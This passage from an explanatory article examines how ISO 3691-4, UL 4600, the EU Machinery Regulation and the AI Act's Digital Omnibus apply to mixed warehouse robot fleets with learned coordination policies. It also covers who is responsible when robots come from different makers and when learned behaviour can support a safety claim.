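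Under ISO 3691-4, the typical protective function detects a person in the truck's path and stops the truck. Two trucks that both have this function can still deadlock and block a fire exit.

R15.08 fits the warehouse's problem better. According to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Part 2 requires a risk assessment of each site before installation and extends this duty to warehouse operators. The article's examples of site hazards are uneven floors, overhead obstructions and tight passages. For a fleet that runs learned policies, the assessment should also list the policies on the site and describe how they behave together. An operator that combines two makes of robot without hiring a specialist has to do this work itself.

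UL 4600 requires developers to argue that their product is safe, without prescribing one test that every product must pass. Developers can therefore more easily include cross-play results or a list of tested teams in their argument. But Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that neither UL 4600 nor the other machine-learning guidance they reviewed is aimed at robot swarms. They add that the ISO standards for industrial and service robots address each robot's safety individually.

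### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027. The original text gives 14 January, but a table from the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions shows that a correction moved the date, and EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, also gives 20 January. According to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), manufacturers must use the old Machinery Directive until 19 January and only the Regulation after that. Robots joining a team therefore come under the old rules if they are sold in December 2026, while identical robots first sold in February 2027 come under the new ones. The Regulation leaves most drones to aviation law.

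Under the new rules, a maker needs an independent assessment for any system with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A safety function is a function that serves a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. A learned policy that only chooses delivery routes probably doesn't have one. This is much harder to argue for a policy that the safety case relies on to keep robots apart.

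The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term still covers a policy whose weights never change after training. The Regulation's introduction exempts software that can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can't learn any more, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. A maker who wants to rely on such a network for safety should ask an assessment body about this before training is finished.

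Several other requirements would help with a changing team, whichever way that question is settled:

- A machine must be able to report at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- Connecting another device to it must not create a hazard, and neither must a lost connection.
- An autonomous mobile machine must work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles that could create a risk, or do both where the risk assessment requires it.
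- Its instructions must describe the areas where it is meant to travel and work.

The Regulation also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to record data about their safety decisions, and the maker must ensure that the data is kept for a year. This duty may not cover a policy without a safety function, but the operator should still keep that policy's records for accident investigations.

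### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act sets detailed duties for high-risk AI, which may include a learned robot fleet. The EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the regulation postpones the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

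The Omnibus also moves machinery to a different part of the AI Act's list of products, which matters more for warehouse robots than the delay. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, explains that this excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. In principle, a robot maker won't need a separate assessment under the Act. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* likewise describes machinery as excluded from the Act's direct application.

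Instead, the European Commission will add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The legal text reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* says that the Commission "shall" do this, although SCL says that it "will be able to". The new requirements could cover cooperation with unfamiliar robots, but the instruction to the Commission does not mention teams.

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of a safety function in the AI Act. According to its introduction, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or better performance do not qualify. A supplier could therefore describe its coordination policy as a way to speed up deliveries, even if the robots would collide more often without it. An operator given such a description should not rely mainly on the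 policy to support a claim about collisions.

In May 2026, before the EU adopted the Omnibus, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones are available, and to take the state of science and technology into account. Tests with unfamiliar partners are now common enough in research that a maker of cooperating robots would struggle to justify leaving them out.

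### Who is responsible for a mixed fleet

Suppose the ten newcomers come from a different maker. Each maker is responsible for its own robots and may never have tested them with the other's. If two robots from different makers collide, each maker may correctly claim that its own robot passed every required test.

The Machinery Regulation partly closes this gap. It treats several machines as one if somebody arranges and controls them to work towards the same end "as an integral whole". The risk assessment must then include the interactions between them. Whoever puts such an assembly together for their own use counts as its manufacturer. In the warehouse, the operator could be the manufacturer, and would then have to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and declare that the whole assembly complies. The assembly's stop controls would also have to stop both makes of robot wherever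 it would be dangerous for one to continue.

Robots of two makes that lift the same beam probably meet this definition. It is less clear whether robots that only share a floor do. They serve the same business and the operator brought them together, but no common controller directs them. If a central system gives orders to both makes through the VDA 5050 interface, the argument for treating them as one machine is stronger, though using the interface doesn't determine who is responsible.

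Adding robots later may also count as a *substantial modification*, in which case the person who makes the change must arrange a new assessment. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Ten new robots that keep left create a new hazard, but the remedy may be a retrained policy, which is not one of the listed measures, so a dangerous change of team could fall outside the definition.

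Operators can avoid some of this uncertainty through their contracts. Each maker should state how its robot detects, brakes and gives way, and what it assumes about other robots. The maker should also supply the robot's actual policy for simulation and announce updates in advance. The contract should name one party responsible for the behaviour of the whole fleet. If no maker or installer accepts this role, the operator should assume the role is its own.

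### Should learned coordination carry a safety claim?

Many safety engineers would let a learned policy steer a robot but would not base any safety claim on it. For example, according to an article in EHS Today, AI can choose routes and avoid congestion, but a separate system with defined, verifiable logic must stop the robot before it hits someone, even if the AI is wrong or has failed.

The article supports this by comparing robots with chatbots that invent facts, but this argument is weak because a warehouse policy is a very different kind of system. The amount of testing that a learned policy would need is a better argument. Engineers rate protective functions by *performance level*. At level d, a common target for detecting people, a dangerous failure occurs less than once in a million hours on average. Engineers can calculate this for a scanner and brakes from the design and the known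 failure rates of the parts, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. To show the same rate by testing alone, the fleet would need about three million robot-hours without a failure. Thirty robots that each drive 6,000 hours a year would take almost 17 years to reach that total, and a change of team would invalidate much of the record.

A claim that rests on a separate layer, like the spacing claim in the example, also survives many changes of policy.

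Certified functions can't do everything that safety requires. A scanner can stop two robots, but it can't clear a fire exit or keep a beam level while the robots carry it together. Those tasks require coordination, so a safety case that leaves coordination out fails to examine the dangers that arise when it goes wrong.

Coordination also affects how often the protective layer has to intervene. Suppose the layer fails in one emergency out of 10,000. If the robots cause ten emergencies a day, a collision occurs about once in 1,000 days. If new teammates raise this to 1,000 emergencies a day, a collision occurs about every ten days, even though the layer is as reliable as before. A safety case that mentions only the layer would miss this hundredfold increase in collisions, which comes from the learned policies.

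Separate protective systems are also limited to the hazards that somebody thought of. EHS Today gives an example from 2018, when a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. According to the article, the robot did what its designers intended, but its safety system did not factor in what it was carrying.

The Machinery Regulation allows machine learning in safety functions, subject to an independent assessment, so the law doesn't require the two to be completely separate. Better evidence could support using a learned policy in a safety function in future, but the Regulation doesn't make such a policy easier to assess.

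For now, it is sensible to rely on learned coordination only for claims that the operator can test at the required level. One example is the claim that the fleet causes no more than ten emergency stops a day. A week of records would clearly show a doubling, and the operator can repeat the measurement after every change of team. Preventing collisions with people should rely on certified functions. Clearing the exit is too important and too rarely needed to depend on learned behaviour, so the alarm should switch the robots to a fixed right-of-way rule that engineers can read and test. If the fleet can't clear the exit under that rule, it should not go into service.
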